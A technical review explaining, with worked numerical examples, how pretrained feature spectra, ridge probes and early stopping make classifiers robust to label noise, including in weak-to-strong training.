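A training set has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and 40% of each are labelled as the other animal. Every cat has the representation (1, 0), every dog has (0, 1), and β is 1. The representations have two patterns, one constant over the cats and one constant over the dogs. Each has s² = 100, so the probe keeps 100/101 of the labels' component along it. Each cat gets a "cat" score of 60/101, or 0.59, and a "dog" score of 40/101, or 0.40. The probe therefore classifies every cat correctly, including the 40 labelled "dog".

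Real representations also contain details that differ from picture to picture. Suppose each picture has an extra coordinate that is zero for all the others. If this coordinate has size 0.1, the individual directions have s² = 0.01 and the probe keeps 1% of the labels' component along them, so a mislabelled cat's scores hardly change. If the coordinate has size 3, s² = 9 and the probe keeps 90%. The mislabelled cat then scores 0.05 for "cat" and 0.94 for "dog", so the probe has memorised its wrong label. In this example, memorisation begins once the probe keeps about a sixth of this component.

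Independent errors favour no pattern over any other. If every label carries an independent error with variance σ², the expected squared size of the errors is σ² along each of the n patterns, and their total *energy* is nσ². The probe keeps this share of it:

share of noise energy kept = (1/n) · Σ [sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + β)]²

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 10 prominent directions, and the factors are close to 1 for those directions and close to 0 for the rest. The probe then keeps about 10/1,000, or 1%, of the noise energy. With 500 prominent directions, it keeps about 50%. Adding data reduces this share as long as the number of prominent directions stays the same. With 50,000 examples and 10 directions, the share is about 0.02%.

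Unlike this kind of noise, flipped labels also change the average label. In the example, they lower the cats' average "cat" label from 1 to 0.6. This change lies along a prominent pattern, so the probe reproduces it in full and removes only the scatter of individual labels around the average. Averaging can therefore recover the right class only if the right label is still the most common one among the examples that the features group together.

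The probe also cannot distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. If the task were to classify whether each animal faces left or right, and the features encoded this only faintly, the correct labels would lie along directions with small singular values, and the probe would filter them out along with the errors. Robustness requires that the features have only a few directions with large singular values and that the correct labels lie along them.

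### Why contrastive features might have this shape

Xue and colleagues set out to prove that contrastive pretraining produces such features without using any labels. Their proof starts from an *augmentation graph*, which they take from work by HaoChen and colleagues (2021). Each node in the graph is an altered copy of an image. The weight of the edge between two copies x and x′ is the probability that both come from the same original x*:

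w(x, x′) = average over all originals x* of P(x | x*) · P(x′ | x*)

They assume that the classes divide into K̄ *sub-classes*, as apples and oranges are sub-classes of fruit, and that these sub-classes are compact and distinguishable in the graph. Sub-classes are *compact* if the edges from any copy to the other copies in its sub-class have weights within a factor of 1 + δ of each other. They are *distinguishable* if an edge between two sub-classes has at most ξ times the weight of an edge inside one. Both δ and ξ should be small.

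HaoChen and colleagues showed that, for one contrastive loss, the best possible representations make the matrix FFᵀ as close as possible to the matrix of edge weights, rescaled to account for how well connected each copy is. The squared singular values of F are then the largest eigenvalues of the rescaled matrix.

When δ and ξ are both zero, this matrix splits into one block per sub-class. In a block for m copies, every entry is 1/m. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 1, and the corresponding pattern is constant over the sub-class. All copies in a sub-class then have the same representation, like the cats in the example above. The true labels are also constant over each sub-class, so they are a linear combination of these K̄ patterns.

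Theorem 4.3 of the paper extends this picture to small positive δ and ξ. The representation matrix has K̄ prominent singular values, the remaining ones add up to something of order √δ + ξ, and most of the clean labels still lie along the prominent patterns. (The steps of the proof bound the squares of the remaining singular values, but the squares are what the probe's factor depends on.)

### From the spectrum to noise tolerance

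Theorem 4.4 adds Gaussian noise with a total variance of σ² per example and trains a ridge probe on the noisy labels. It bounds the average squared distance between the probe's scores and the true labels of the training examples:

error ≤ [β/(1 + β)]² + O(δ + ξ) + σ² · (K̄/n) · [1/(1 + β)]² + σ² · O((√δ + ξ)/β)

O(…) denotes a quantity of at most that order. The main terms follow from the ridge factor. Prominent directions have s² = 1, so the probe keeps 1/(1 + β) of the labels along them and loses β/(1 + β). This loss is the *bias*. The *variance* is the noise the probe keeps, and K̄/n is the share of noise energy along K̄ directions. With 1,000 examples, ten sub-classes, β = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the main bias and variance terms are both about 0.008, compared with a label noise energy of 1 per example.

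If the same 1,000 examples formed 500 sub-classes, each sub-class would contain two examples on average. Averaging two labels removes only half of the noise energy, so features with 500 prominent directions give the classifier little protection from label errors.

The last term in the bound limits how small β can be. Lowering β reduces the bias but lets in more noise along the fainter directions. The bound is only useful if β is far above √δ + ξ and far below 1. If δ is 0.01, then √δ is 0.1, which leaves only a narrow range for β.

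Theorem 4.5 replaces the Gaussian noise with flipped labels and assumes that no edges run between sub-classes. Let α be the share of wrong labels, and let c be the largest share of any sub-class's errors that go to a single wrong class. Let r be the size of the largest sub-class divided by the size of the smallest. The probe predicts the true class of every training example, mislabelled ones included, as long as

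α < 1/(1 + r·c) − O(√δ/β)

Without the final correction, the limits for ten classes are as follows.

| How the errors fall | c | Equal sub-classes | Largest twice the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the other nine classes | 1/9 | 90% | 82% |
| Half of them to one class | 1/2 | 67% | 50% |
| All to one class | 1 | 50% | 33% |

With equal sub-classes, the formula gives the same limits as the earlier label-counting argument, 90% and 50%. The theorem also shows that a probe on ideal contrastive features reaches this limit without anyone specifying which pictures belong together.

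The theorem defines α over the whole training set, but it can only hold if every sub-class has a similar share of the errors. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong and the errors fill two of ten equal classes. Those two classes then have no correct labels to learn from, even though 20% is far below every limit in the table. Human errors tend to concentrate in particular classes, such as trucks and automobiles, and averaging within a group can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

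Xue and colleagues warn against concluding that tolerance to symmetric noise rises with the number of classes, although the formula suggests it. Overlap between sub-classes disturbs the singular values and rotates the prominent directions by an amount of order K̄^(5/2) · ξ. Going from 10 sub-classes to 100 multiplies this by about 316. In their experiments, a linear classifier on SimCLR features did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same noise level.

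### How close real features come to the ideal

The compactness assumption is very demanding. For large sub-classes, the proof bounds the squares of the remaining singular values by √((1 + δ)⁶ − 1). If edge weights within a sub-class differ by up to 1% (δ = 0.01), this bound is 0.25, compared with 1 for the prominent directions. At 10% it is 0.88, and above roughly 12% it exceeds 1, the maximum possible eigenvalue of this matrix, so it gives no information.

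Photographs are far less uniform than that. Two crops of one cat picture are far more likely to share an original than crops of two different cats. If real networks still give different cats similar representations, it is probably partly because networks tend to map similar inputs to similar outputs, which the graph leaves out. Theorem 4.3 therefore shows how label-free training could produce robust features, but it doesn't predict how robust a particular SimCLR network will be. It also assumes that pretraining finds the exact minimum of its loss, which real training only approaches.

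Xue and colleagues prove their results for training examples, whereas users care about accuracy on new ones. To justify this, they compared the accuracy of linear classifiers on SimCLR features for new images with their accuracy on the training images, measured against the training images' true labels. The two accuracies rose and fell together, most closely at high noise. The ridge argument gives a reason to expect this. If the representations vary along the same directions and by the same amounts in new data as in the training sample, the expected noise in the scores is the same for both.

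These theorems cover only contrastive training, not supervised ImageNet features or language models. The mechanism could still apply to those, because the ridge calculation doesn't depend on how the features were learned. Szczecina and colleagues found that a probe on frozen DINOv2 features lost less accuracy to label noise than the fine-tuned network did. This is consistent with the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than a measured spectrum would be.

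According to Xue and colleagues, the earlier paper *Demystifying How Self-Supervised Features Improve Training from Noisy Labels* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studied a linear classifier for two classes. It assumed that the representations follow a Gaussian distribution and did not address where they come from. This assumption makes the effect of label noise easy to calculate. Suppose two equally common classes have mean representations μ and −μ, and a share τ of the labels in each class is wrong. The examples labelled as the first class then have the mean (1 − τ)μ − τμ = (1 − 2τ)μ. At 40% noise, the labelled means are a fifth as far apart as the true ones, but the line between them has the same direction.

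Xue and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues neither justify the Gaussian assumption nor connect it to self-supervised learning. Their own theory makes that connection but relies on assumptions about the augmentation graph that are also hard to check.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023) measures the spectra of real features when the wrong labels are in the pretraining data. As the share of wrong labels grows, the largest singular value shrinks and the singular values become more equal, so the features spread over more dimensions. By the ridge calculation, a probe on features with a flatter spectrum should fit more of the noise in the target task's labels, so noisy pretraining data ought to remove some of the robustness that pretraining brings. The measurements don't test this prediction, because they cover only errors in the pretraining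 labels.

A flatter spectrum can also help. In *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), 5% noise in the pretraining labels improved linear probes on in-distribution data, although noise hurt them on out-of-distribution data. The 2023 paper suggests that features which span more dimensions give a better starting point for new tasks. With completely random pretraining labels, the spectrum flattens further but the features no longer generalise. These results are consistent with a conflict between the two requirements for robustness. Features concentrated in very few directions keep out nearly all the noise, but they are more likely to leave out something the correct labels depend on.

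### The same filter in weak-to-strong training

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) extends this approach to weak supervision and treats the weak supervisor and the strong student as ridge probes on different features.

Let P_w be the operation that multiplies the labels' component along each of the supervisor's directions by its factor s²/(s² + β), and let P_s be the same operation for the student. These use only the *principal* part of the features, meaning directions along which the training sample reflects the wider population. If y holds the true labels of the student's n training examples, the supervisor outputs roughly P_w·y. Its errors are the remainder, (I − P_w)y, where I leaves y unchanged. The main theorem states that the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the strong ceiling's is approximately

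(1/n) · ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²

This quantity measures the part of the correct answer that the student's features can represent but the supervisor's can't. The student reproduces the supervisor's errors that lie along the prominent directions of the student's features and filters out the rest.

An example from the paper shows both effects. The label y is a random number with variance 1. The student has a feature equal to y, and the supervisor has a blurred version, √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is independent noise. If η is 0.6, the supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, with a mean squared error of 0.40. Of this, 0.16 comes from shrinking y to 0.6y and 0.24 comes from ζ. The student's main feature is independent of ζ, so the error from ζ averages out and the student's error is 0.16. The ceiling's error is zero, so the PGR, measured by squared error, is 60%. If the task were only to predict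 whether y is positive, the shrinkage wouldn't matter and the student would make almost no mistakes.

In this example the student also has a great many faint random features, which let it reproduce the supervisor's outputs on its training data almost perfectly. It still does better than the supervisor on new data. This is known as *benign overfitting*, and the cats and dogs show how it can happen. When each picture's individual coordinate had size 3, the probe memorised the wrong labels. But a new cat has a new coordinate, for which the probe has learned no weight, so it scores 0.55 (60/110) for "cat" and 0.36 (40/110) for "dog", and the probe classifies it correctly. Resisting memorisation on the training set, as in the theorems about contrastive features, is therefore only one way to be robust.

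Computing this gap requires the true labels, so Xue and colleagues replace it with the maximum of ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖ over all label vectors y with norm 1. This metric can be computed from the two models' representations alone. A low value means that the supervisor's features cover nearly everything prominent in the student's. In three experiments, they kept the student model fixed, varied the supervisor, and checked whether the metric ranked the supervisors in the same order as the resulting students' errors.

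| Task | Strong student | Weak supervisors | Student's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules, 3 datasets | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear model on embeddings |
| Moral judgements, 2 datasets | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Linear classifier on embeddings |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole network |

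They report strong rank correlations in all three. With Qwen-7B, the lowest correlation across all the settings they tried was about 0.6, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking, even though the theorem does not cover fine-tuning a whole network. The metric also ranked models correctly in some cases where model size did not. Some of the narrower molecular models were better supervisors than wider ones, probably because they were pretrained for longer.

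The Qwen results depend on labels more than the metric's definition suggests. Computing the metric requires choosing how many directions count as principal and how strong the effective penalty is. Xue and colleagues tried up to 98 combinations of these settings for each dataset and reported the best, which can be identified only by knowing the students' true errors.

The correlations are also with the student's error, not its gain over the supervisor. A better supervisor will usually produce a better student even if the student only imitates it. Xue and colleagues compared their metric with model size and the number of principal dimensions, but the supervisor's accuracy would be a stronger baseline. Because each experiment uses a single student, the results help in choosing a supervisor for a given student, but they don't show whether students with better pretrained features recover more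 of the gap.

### Errors that the two models do not share

A supervisor can also err because its own training labels were noisy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. They assume that the supervisor's and student's features both represent the task well, so most of the supervisor's error comes from noise in the n labels it trained on. The student then trains on N examples labelled by the supervisor.

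The theory uses three measures of the features. The *intrinsic dimensions* d_w and d_s are the numbers of directions that the supervisor's and the student's features span. The *correlation dimension* d_sw measures the overlap between them. It is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles, and it equals the smaller dimension if one set contains the other. For Gaussian features and label noise with variance σ², the errors due to noise are

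supervisor: σ²/(n − d_w − 1) · d_w

student: σ²/(n − d_w − 1) · [d_sw + (d_s/N) · (d_w − d_sw)]

The student reproduces all of the supervisor's error in the directions they share, no matter how many examples it trains on. In the other directions, it keeps only d_s/N of the error, because a probe with d_s prominent directions and N examples keeps that fraction of any noise unrelated to its features, as calculated above.

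In Dong and colleagues' example of recognising makes of car, a student might use the logo while its supervisor uses the shape of the body. The supervisor's mistakes then depend on details of body shape that have little to do with logos, so they affect the student much as random label noise would.

With d_w = 200 and d_s = 100, the formula leaves the student with these shares of the supervisor's noise-related error:

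| Overlap d_sw | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 32.5% | 25.1% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.1% |

In simulations with these dimensions, the measured errors followed the formulas. With an overlap of 10, a reasonable number of true labels and many supervisor-labelled examples, the student beat both its supervisor and the same strong model trained directly on the small set of true labels. With an overlap of 90, it beat only the supervisor. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise until it no longer dominated, the student sometimes didn't beat even the supervisor.

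These simulations are an extreme case. In the setup Dong and colleagues describe, the function to be learned has an average variance of about 0.0003, while the noise in the main runs has a variance of 0.01. With an overlap of 10, the supervisor's features capture less than a fifth of the function. The assumption that both models represent the task well therefore holds only relative to the noise. If both represented it well in absolute terms, the overlap could never be zero, because both sets of features would have to contain the task's direction.

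They also tested the idea on UTKFace, which contains 23,708 photographs of faces labelled by age. The student was a linear probe on CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, and the supervisors were probes on five image classifiers of the ResNet family. PGR tended to be higher when the overlap was small relative to d_w, and when the student had the lower intrinsic dimension. Adding random noise to the age labels raised PGR further, as one would expect if the student's advantage comes from averaging out noise.

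The evidence on overlap is weaker than it looks, because the features of two separately trained networks have no common coordinates. When the numbers of coordinates differ, Dong and colleagues align the features with a random rotation before measuring the overlap. But a random rotation destroys any real correspondence between the features, so the expected overlap depends only on the numbers of dimensions, not on what the features encode. Concurrent work by Goel and colleagues (2025) may support the general idea better. Dong and colleagues cite it for a strong negative correlation between the similarity of two models and the gain from weak-to-strong training.

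The two theories seem to favor opposite choices of supervisor. Xue and colleagues predict a better student when the supervisor's features cover more of the student's, while Dong and colleagues predict a larger gain when the features overlap less. They differ because they assume different sources of error. In Xue and colleagues' theory, the supervisor makes errors because its features lack some information, which the student then can't learn from its labels. In Dong and colleagues' theory, the supervisor's features are good enough but it has learned from noisy labels, and different features help the student avoid inheriting that noise. A real weak model probably has both problems, so predicting the gain requires some estimate of which one dominates as well as a measure of similarity.

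## Why fine-tuning fits correct labels before wrong ones

The ridge calculation describes a probe on frozen features. With enough fine-tuning, a network can usually fit every label, right or wrong. Pretrained networks still resist wrong labels for much of fine-tuning, so their robustness must depend on which labels they fit first and how long they take to fit the rest.

### Simple patterns first

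Networks fit correct labels earlier than wrong ones even when they start from random weights. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on real images for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. The network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences in how often each example was classified correctly were no larger than chance would produce. Real data therefore contain patterns that a network learns almost immediately, whatever its starting weights.

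They also counted the images whose predicted class would change after a very small change to the pixels. Networks trained on random inputs or random labels had many more such images than networks trained on real data, which suggests that memorising requires a more complicated rule.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels. The network at first predicted the true class of many mislabelled training images, but later predicted their wrong labels instead.

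### Why the wrong labels take over

The gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss accounts for both phases. In a linear classifier, each example x moves the weights for a class in proportion to

x · (y − p)

where y is 1 if the example carries that class's label and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the class.

Suppose the inputs of two classes cluster around v and −v, and 40% of the labels are wrong. At the start p is 0.5 for every example, so every example pushes the weights equally hard. Correct labels push them towards v and wrong labels push them away. The net push is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 towards v, compared with 0.5 if every label were correct. The details that differ between examples push the weights in many directions, so their effects largely cancel. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes the same cancellation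 early in the training of deep networks.

As the classifier's predictions move closer to the correct labels, the correctly labelled examples contribute less to the gradient and the mislabelled ones contribute more. Once the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the two contributions cancel (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6) and progress along v stops. After that, the classifier can reduce the training loss only by using details of individual examples to memorise them.

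Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier goes through both phases when the clusters are tight enough and the inputs have more dimensions than there are correctly labelled training examples but fewer than there are training examples in total. For the first phase, they proved only that accuracy on the mislabelled examples ends up higher than it began. For the second, they proved that the classifier eventually fits every wrong training label, but this result doesn't cover its accuracy on new examples.

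*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a similar result for neural networks with more weights than training examples, under assumptions about the structure of the data. During the first few steps, while the weights are near their starting values, the network fits only the correct labels. Fitting the wrong ones requires moving the weights far from those values, which takes many more steps.

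### Using the first phase to correct the second

Early-learning regularisation (ELR), the robust method that Liu and colleagues built on this analysis, uses the network's early predictions to counteract wrong labels later. For each example it keeps a target t, a running average of the network's past predictions, and adds a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/n) · Σ log(1 − p · t)

Here p and t are lists of class probabilities, λ sets the strength of the term, and the sum runs over the n training examples. The term falls as p and t agree more closely. In the gradient, it changes each example's p − y to p − y + λg, where the entry of g for class c is

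g_c = [p_c / (1 − p · t)] · Σₖ (tₖ − t_c) pₖ

Suppose a network assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 80% for "cat" and 20% for "dog", and the target has the same probabilities. Then p · t is 0.68 and the "cat" entry of g is −0.3. With λ = 3, the value Xue and colleagues used on CIFAR, the extra term is −0.9.

| Label on the cat picture | p − y for "cat" | With ELR |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" (wrong) | 0.8 | −0.1 |
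| "cat" (correct) | −0.2 | −1.1 |

A positive number lowers the "cat" score and a negative number raises it. ELR almost exactly cancels the effect of the wrong label. It also keeps the correctly labelled picture influential after its ordinary gradient has faded. Liu and colleagues contrast this with methods that train only on examples with a small loss. These are mostly easy examples with small gradients, so learning slows down.

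ELR's targets come from the network's early predictions, so if a network classifies blurred trucks as automobiles from the start, ELR will reinforce the mistake. Xue and colleagues point out that under extreme noise, memorisation starts before the network has formed good targets, and argue that pretraining gives it time to form them. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, contrastive pretraining raised the accuracy of ELR from 23.4% to 35.9%. But the pretrained network reached 36.7% without ELR, so all of the improvement came from pretraining. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, however, adding ELR to the pretrained network raised accuracy by almost six points.

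### How quickly a network fits each direction

The *Jacobian* makes it possible to calculate how long memorisation takes. It is a matrix J with one row for each output of the network on each training example and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes when that weight changes. While the weights W stay near their starting values W₀,

outputs ≈ starting outputs + J(W − W₀)

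The network then behaves like a linear model in which J plays the part that the matrix of representations F played for the probe.

Suppose that gradient descent with learning rate η minimises half the squared error. Let rₜ be the labels minus the network's outputs after t steps. Each step changes the weights by ηJᵀrₜ, which changes the outputs by ηJJᵀrₜ, so

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηJJᵀ) rₜ

The singular value decomposition again separates the directions. Along a direction with singular value s, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηs². After t steps, the share of the initial error that the network has removed is

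fitted share = 1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ

With η = 0.1, the shares are as follows.

| s² | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

After 30 steps the network has fitted nearly everything along the most prominent direction and almost nothing along the faintest one. Stopping there has much the same effect as a ridge penalty with β = 1/(ηt), or about 0.33, which would keep 75%, 23% and 3% of the fit along the three directions, from most to least prominent. Unlike the protection from a penalty, the protection from stopping early weakens if training continues.

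In the earlier example of 100 cats and 100 dogs with 40% of their labels swapped, a linear probe that starts from zero weights with η = 0.01 fits the class averages almost completely in one step. Each picture also has a coordinate of its own, and the probe begins to predict the wrong labels once it has fitted about a sixth of the labels' component along these individual directions. This takes about 18 steps if the coordinate has size 1. Shrinking these minor directions by a factor of ten, so that the coordinate has size 0.1, delays memorisation by a factor of a hundred, to about 1,800 steps.

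The formula is also consistent with Li and colleagues' result about distance. Producing an output of size a along a direction requires a weight change of a/s, so the weights must move ten times as far when s is 0.1 as when it is 1. The linear approximation fails once the weights have moved far enough to change the Jacobian, but the ordering may still hold. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) cites a related result for deep linear networks, which have several layers with no nonlinear steps between them. These networks first learn the directions with large singular values in the correlation between inputs and outputs, and fit the noisy directions late.

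### What pretraining does to the Jacobian

Xue and colleagues tested whether pretraining changes the Jacobian in this way. They trained ResNet-32, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels flipped, starting from either random or SimCLR-pretrained weights. Before training on the noisy labels, they computed each network's Jacobian on 1,000 images.

Pretraining made the small singular values much smaller. The network that started from random weights fitted many wrong labels within a few epochs, while the pretrained one took far longer, as the formula predicts. During this delay, it reached high test accuracy. It eventually overfit, and more readily than a classifier on frozen features, especially at high noise. A short fine-tuning schedule, like the ten epochs that Hendrycks and colleagues used, may well end before the network overfits.

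The pretrained network's prominent directions were hardly any better aligned with the correct labels than the random network's. The correct labels of 1,000 images form a vector of length √1000, or about 31.6. Its projection onto the ten most prominent directions had length 10.06 for the pretrained network and 10.01 for the random one. Another measure, which gives more weight to directions with large singular values, was about 4% higher for the pretrained network.

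Alignment alone would therefore predict nearly equal robustness for the two networks, but they memorised at very different speeds. Alignment determines how much of the correct answer a network learns quickly, but how soon it fits everything else depends on the small singular values. Pretraining can make the correct concept relatively easier to learn by making the alternatives harder. This could increase salience, which compares the correct concept with the alternatives, without changing the correct concept's own direction.

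But the alignment measurement may not reflect how well the directions separate the classes. A direction that raises all ten class scores equally on every image captures a length of exactly 10 from any labels for 1,000 images, right or wrong. If that direction is among the ten most prominent ones, the measurement depends very little on which image belongs to which class. In that case, pretraining might have improved alignment along less prominent directions that do separate the classes. The finding about small singular values doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a single architecture at one noise rate.

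Robust methods can also exploit this delay. Before applying Crust at extreme noise, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network for about 20 epochs, then replaced the labels of a randomly chosen half of the training examples with the network's predictions. Some of the 44-point gain they report for Crust may come from this relabelling.

### Whether early stopping is necessary

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) report that early stopping makes no visible difference for large, deep image networks, although it ought to help if networks learn the general pattern first and memorise later. They trained networks from scratch on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR-10 with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random.

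In shallow networks and networks with fixed random features, error on new images of cats and dogs fell, then rose as the networks fitted the automobiles' labels, as the older account predicts. The larger and deeper networks reached their lowest error only after they had fitted all of those labels, and their error hardly rose over the rest of the 1,500 epochs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found the same pattern with cross-entropy loss and augmented images, and with up to 80% of the labels random.

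Using automobiles makes this an easy test, because a network might store the automobile labels without disturbing what it has learned about cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore also gave random labels to some of the cat and dog pictures. With cross-entropy and augmentation, the error on new pictures again stayed close to its minimum. With squared loss, some of the deeper networks got visibly worse late in training, but by less than the shallow ones.

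They then analysed a simpler model in which this behaviour can be proved. A share ε of the labels is random, and the rest follow a linear rule. The learner is a *kernel method*, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. In high dimensions, the matrix of similarities between training inputs behaves like

μ₁² · C + μ⋆² · I

The matrix C contains the linear similarities that the rule depends on. The identity matrix I gives every training example a direction of its own, through which the learner can store that example's label. With unlimited training the learner fits every label exactly. On new inputs, however, it keeps only this share of what it learned along a direction where C has eigenvalue s:

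s/(s + b), with b = μ⋆²/μ₁²

This is the ridge factor, with b in place of β and s in place of s². The individual directions absorb the random labels, and because a new input doesn't share them, they act as a built-in ridge penalty. Early stopping helps only if this penalty is too weak, which is the case when

b < π/[2(1 − ε)²] − 1

The limit is about 1.5 when 20% of the labels are random and about 5.3 when half of them are, so noisier labels require a stronger penalty. If b exceeds the limit, the error falls throughout training but ends higher than it could have. If b equals the limit, training to the end gives a lower error than any other kernel of this type reaches at any stopping time.

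The theory shows that fitting noise can be harmless, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open whether deep networks learn features that make it harmless. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues conjectured that a network with more capacity can fit noise without interfering with what it has learned from real data. In their MNIST experiments, larger networks did better when part of the training set was noise, but they did not see this when they used random labels on CIFAR-10.

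Most of the earlier results are compatible with the 2026 ones. Liu and colleagues proved that a classifier eventually fits the wrong labels, as the deep networks also did. Li and colleagues showed that stopping early is sufficient for robustness, not that it is necessary. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained to fit every label did worse as the noise increased, but a network can do worse than it would with clean labels without having done better earlier in training.

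The remaining disagreement is about how test accuracy changes during training. Szczecina and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, and its test accuracy fell sharply after its peak. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used only two classes, and in their main experiments every cat and dog had a correct label. When they did put random labels on cats and dogs, these made up a fifth of the training images. About half of those labels were correct by chance, so the noise rate was only about 10%. Their hypothesis covers large, deep image networks in general, which is more than these two-class tests support. It also doesn't apply to Tänzer and colleagues' text experiments, in which BERT got worse on new text once it began to memorise.

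### Overfitting to a weak supervisor

Large student models can benefit from early stopping when a weak model, the supervisor, provides their labels. When Burns and colleagues trained students to predict which chatbot reply a person would prefer, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse well before the end of the first epoch. Students closer in size to their supervisors usually kept improving.

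A student sees each example only once during the first epoch, so if it gets worse in that time, the cause can't be memorising individual labels through repetition. It must be learning something general about the supervisor's mistakes, which a student can partly predict from the input. Such mistakes can lie along fairly prominent directions of the Jacobian. If the correct concept has s² = 1 and the pattern of mistakes has s² = 0.1, the student in the table above has fitted 96% of the concept and 26% of the mistakes after 30 steps, but it has fitted 95% of the mistakes after 300.

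Burns and colleagues estimated how much training too long hurts by stopping each student when its accuracy on true labels was highest. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot task and about 15 points on the language tasks. These gains may be slightly too high, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value.

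Using true labels to decide when to stop training is impractical, because anyone who had enough of them could train on them instead. A practical alternative is to stop when the student best matches the weak labels. On the language tasks, stopping by the true labels did about 10 points better than this, so stopping by the weak labels gives only a small part of the benefit.

Burns and colleagues also tried a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. This resembles ELR, except that ELR uses an average of past predictions. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the added term reduced the advantage of using true labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop training from about 15 points to about 5. So much of the performance lost by stopping at the wrong time seems to come from fitting weak labels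 that the student's own predictions had at some point contradicted.

### When more data makes stopping necessary

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a case in which the amount of weakly labelled data determines whether the student needs to stop training early. Each input has three patches, two with signals about the class and one with random noise. A signal can be *easy* or *hard*. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. A hard signal can appear with either sign, and what a linear network learns from one sign cancels what it learns from the other, so it can't use the signal. A two-layer network can learn both signs with separate filters.

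The weak supervisor is a linear network. It correctly labels almost all inputs that have an easy signal, but can only guess when both signals are hard. In the simulations, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had one of each kind and 30% had only hard ones. Guessing mislabels about half of the last group, or 15% of all inputs, which matches the supervisor's measured accuracy of 85.1%.

The strong student can do better than its supervisor because some inputs contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly using the easy signal, and the student learns from the same labels what the hard signal means. The student can then classify inputs that have only hard signals. Neither network is pretrained, so a student can correct its supervisor's mistakes without pretraining.

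What happens next depends on how many examples the supervisor labels. Oh and colleagues distinguish two regimes:

- **Scarce data.** The student fits its training labels mainly by memorising the noise patches. It ends up fitting all of them, wrong ones included. If it has enough examples, it also learns the hard signals and classifies new inputs well, which is benign overfitting. If it has too few, it keeps making errors on inputs with only hard signals, as its supervisor does.
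- **Abundant data.** The student learns both kinds of signal before it memorises much noise. At an early point in training, it predicts the true label of every training example, including the ones its supervisor got wrong, and makes almost no errors on new inputs. With further training its accuracy can fall back to about the supervisor's level.

The theorem for scarce data puts the boundary between success and failure at a constant value of

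N · p_b² · ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d)

where N is the number of weakly labelled examples, p_b is the share of mixed inputs, ‖ν‖ is the strength of the hard signal, σ is the size of the noise and d is the dimension of a patch. With the values in the simulations, this is about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000. The student trained on 75 examples did no better than its supervisor, and the one trained on 2,000 beat it without early stopping. With 20,000 examples, the student came close to perfect accuracy early on and then got worse.

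Oh and colleagues prove the early success with abundant data but only observe the later decline. Their explanation for the decline resembles Liu and colleagues' account of how gradients change. Once the student has learned the signals, its correctly labelled examples barely affect the weights. The mislabelled examples, which all contain only hard signals, then dominate the gradient and undo what the student has learned about those signals. When data is scarce, memorising noise keeps the examples' influence more even, so the correct labels continue to outweigh the wrong ones.

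This would explain why more data can lower a student's final accuracy, even though it helps against independent errors. According to Oh and colleagues, early stopping is also essential in a theory by Medvedev and colleagues (2025) when the student has effectively unlimited weakly labelled data.

The evidence from real images is weak. Oh and colleagues paired MNIST digits, dimmed some to create hard signals, and surrounded the digits with noise. The task was to classify the digits as even or odd.

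| Weakly labelled examples | Supervisor | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. But the gains are averages over five runs, and the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points, so the fall from 2.4 to 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

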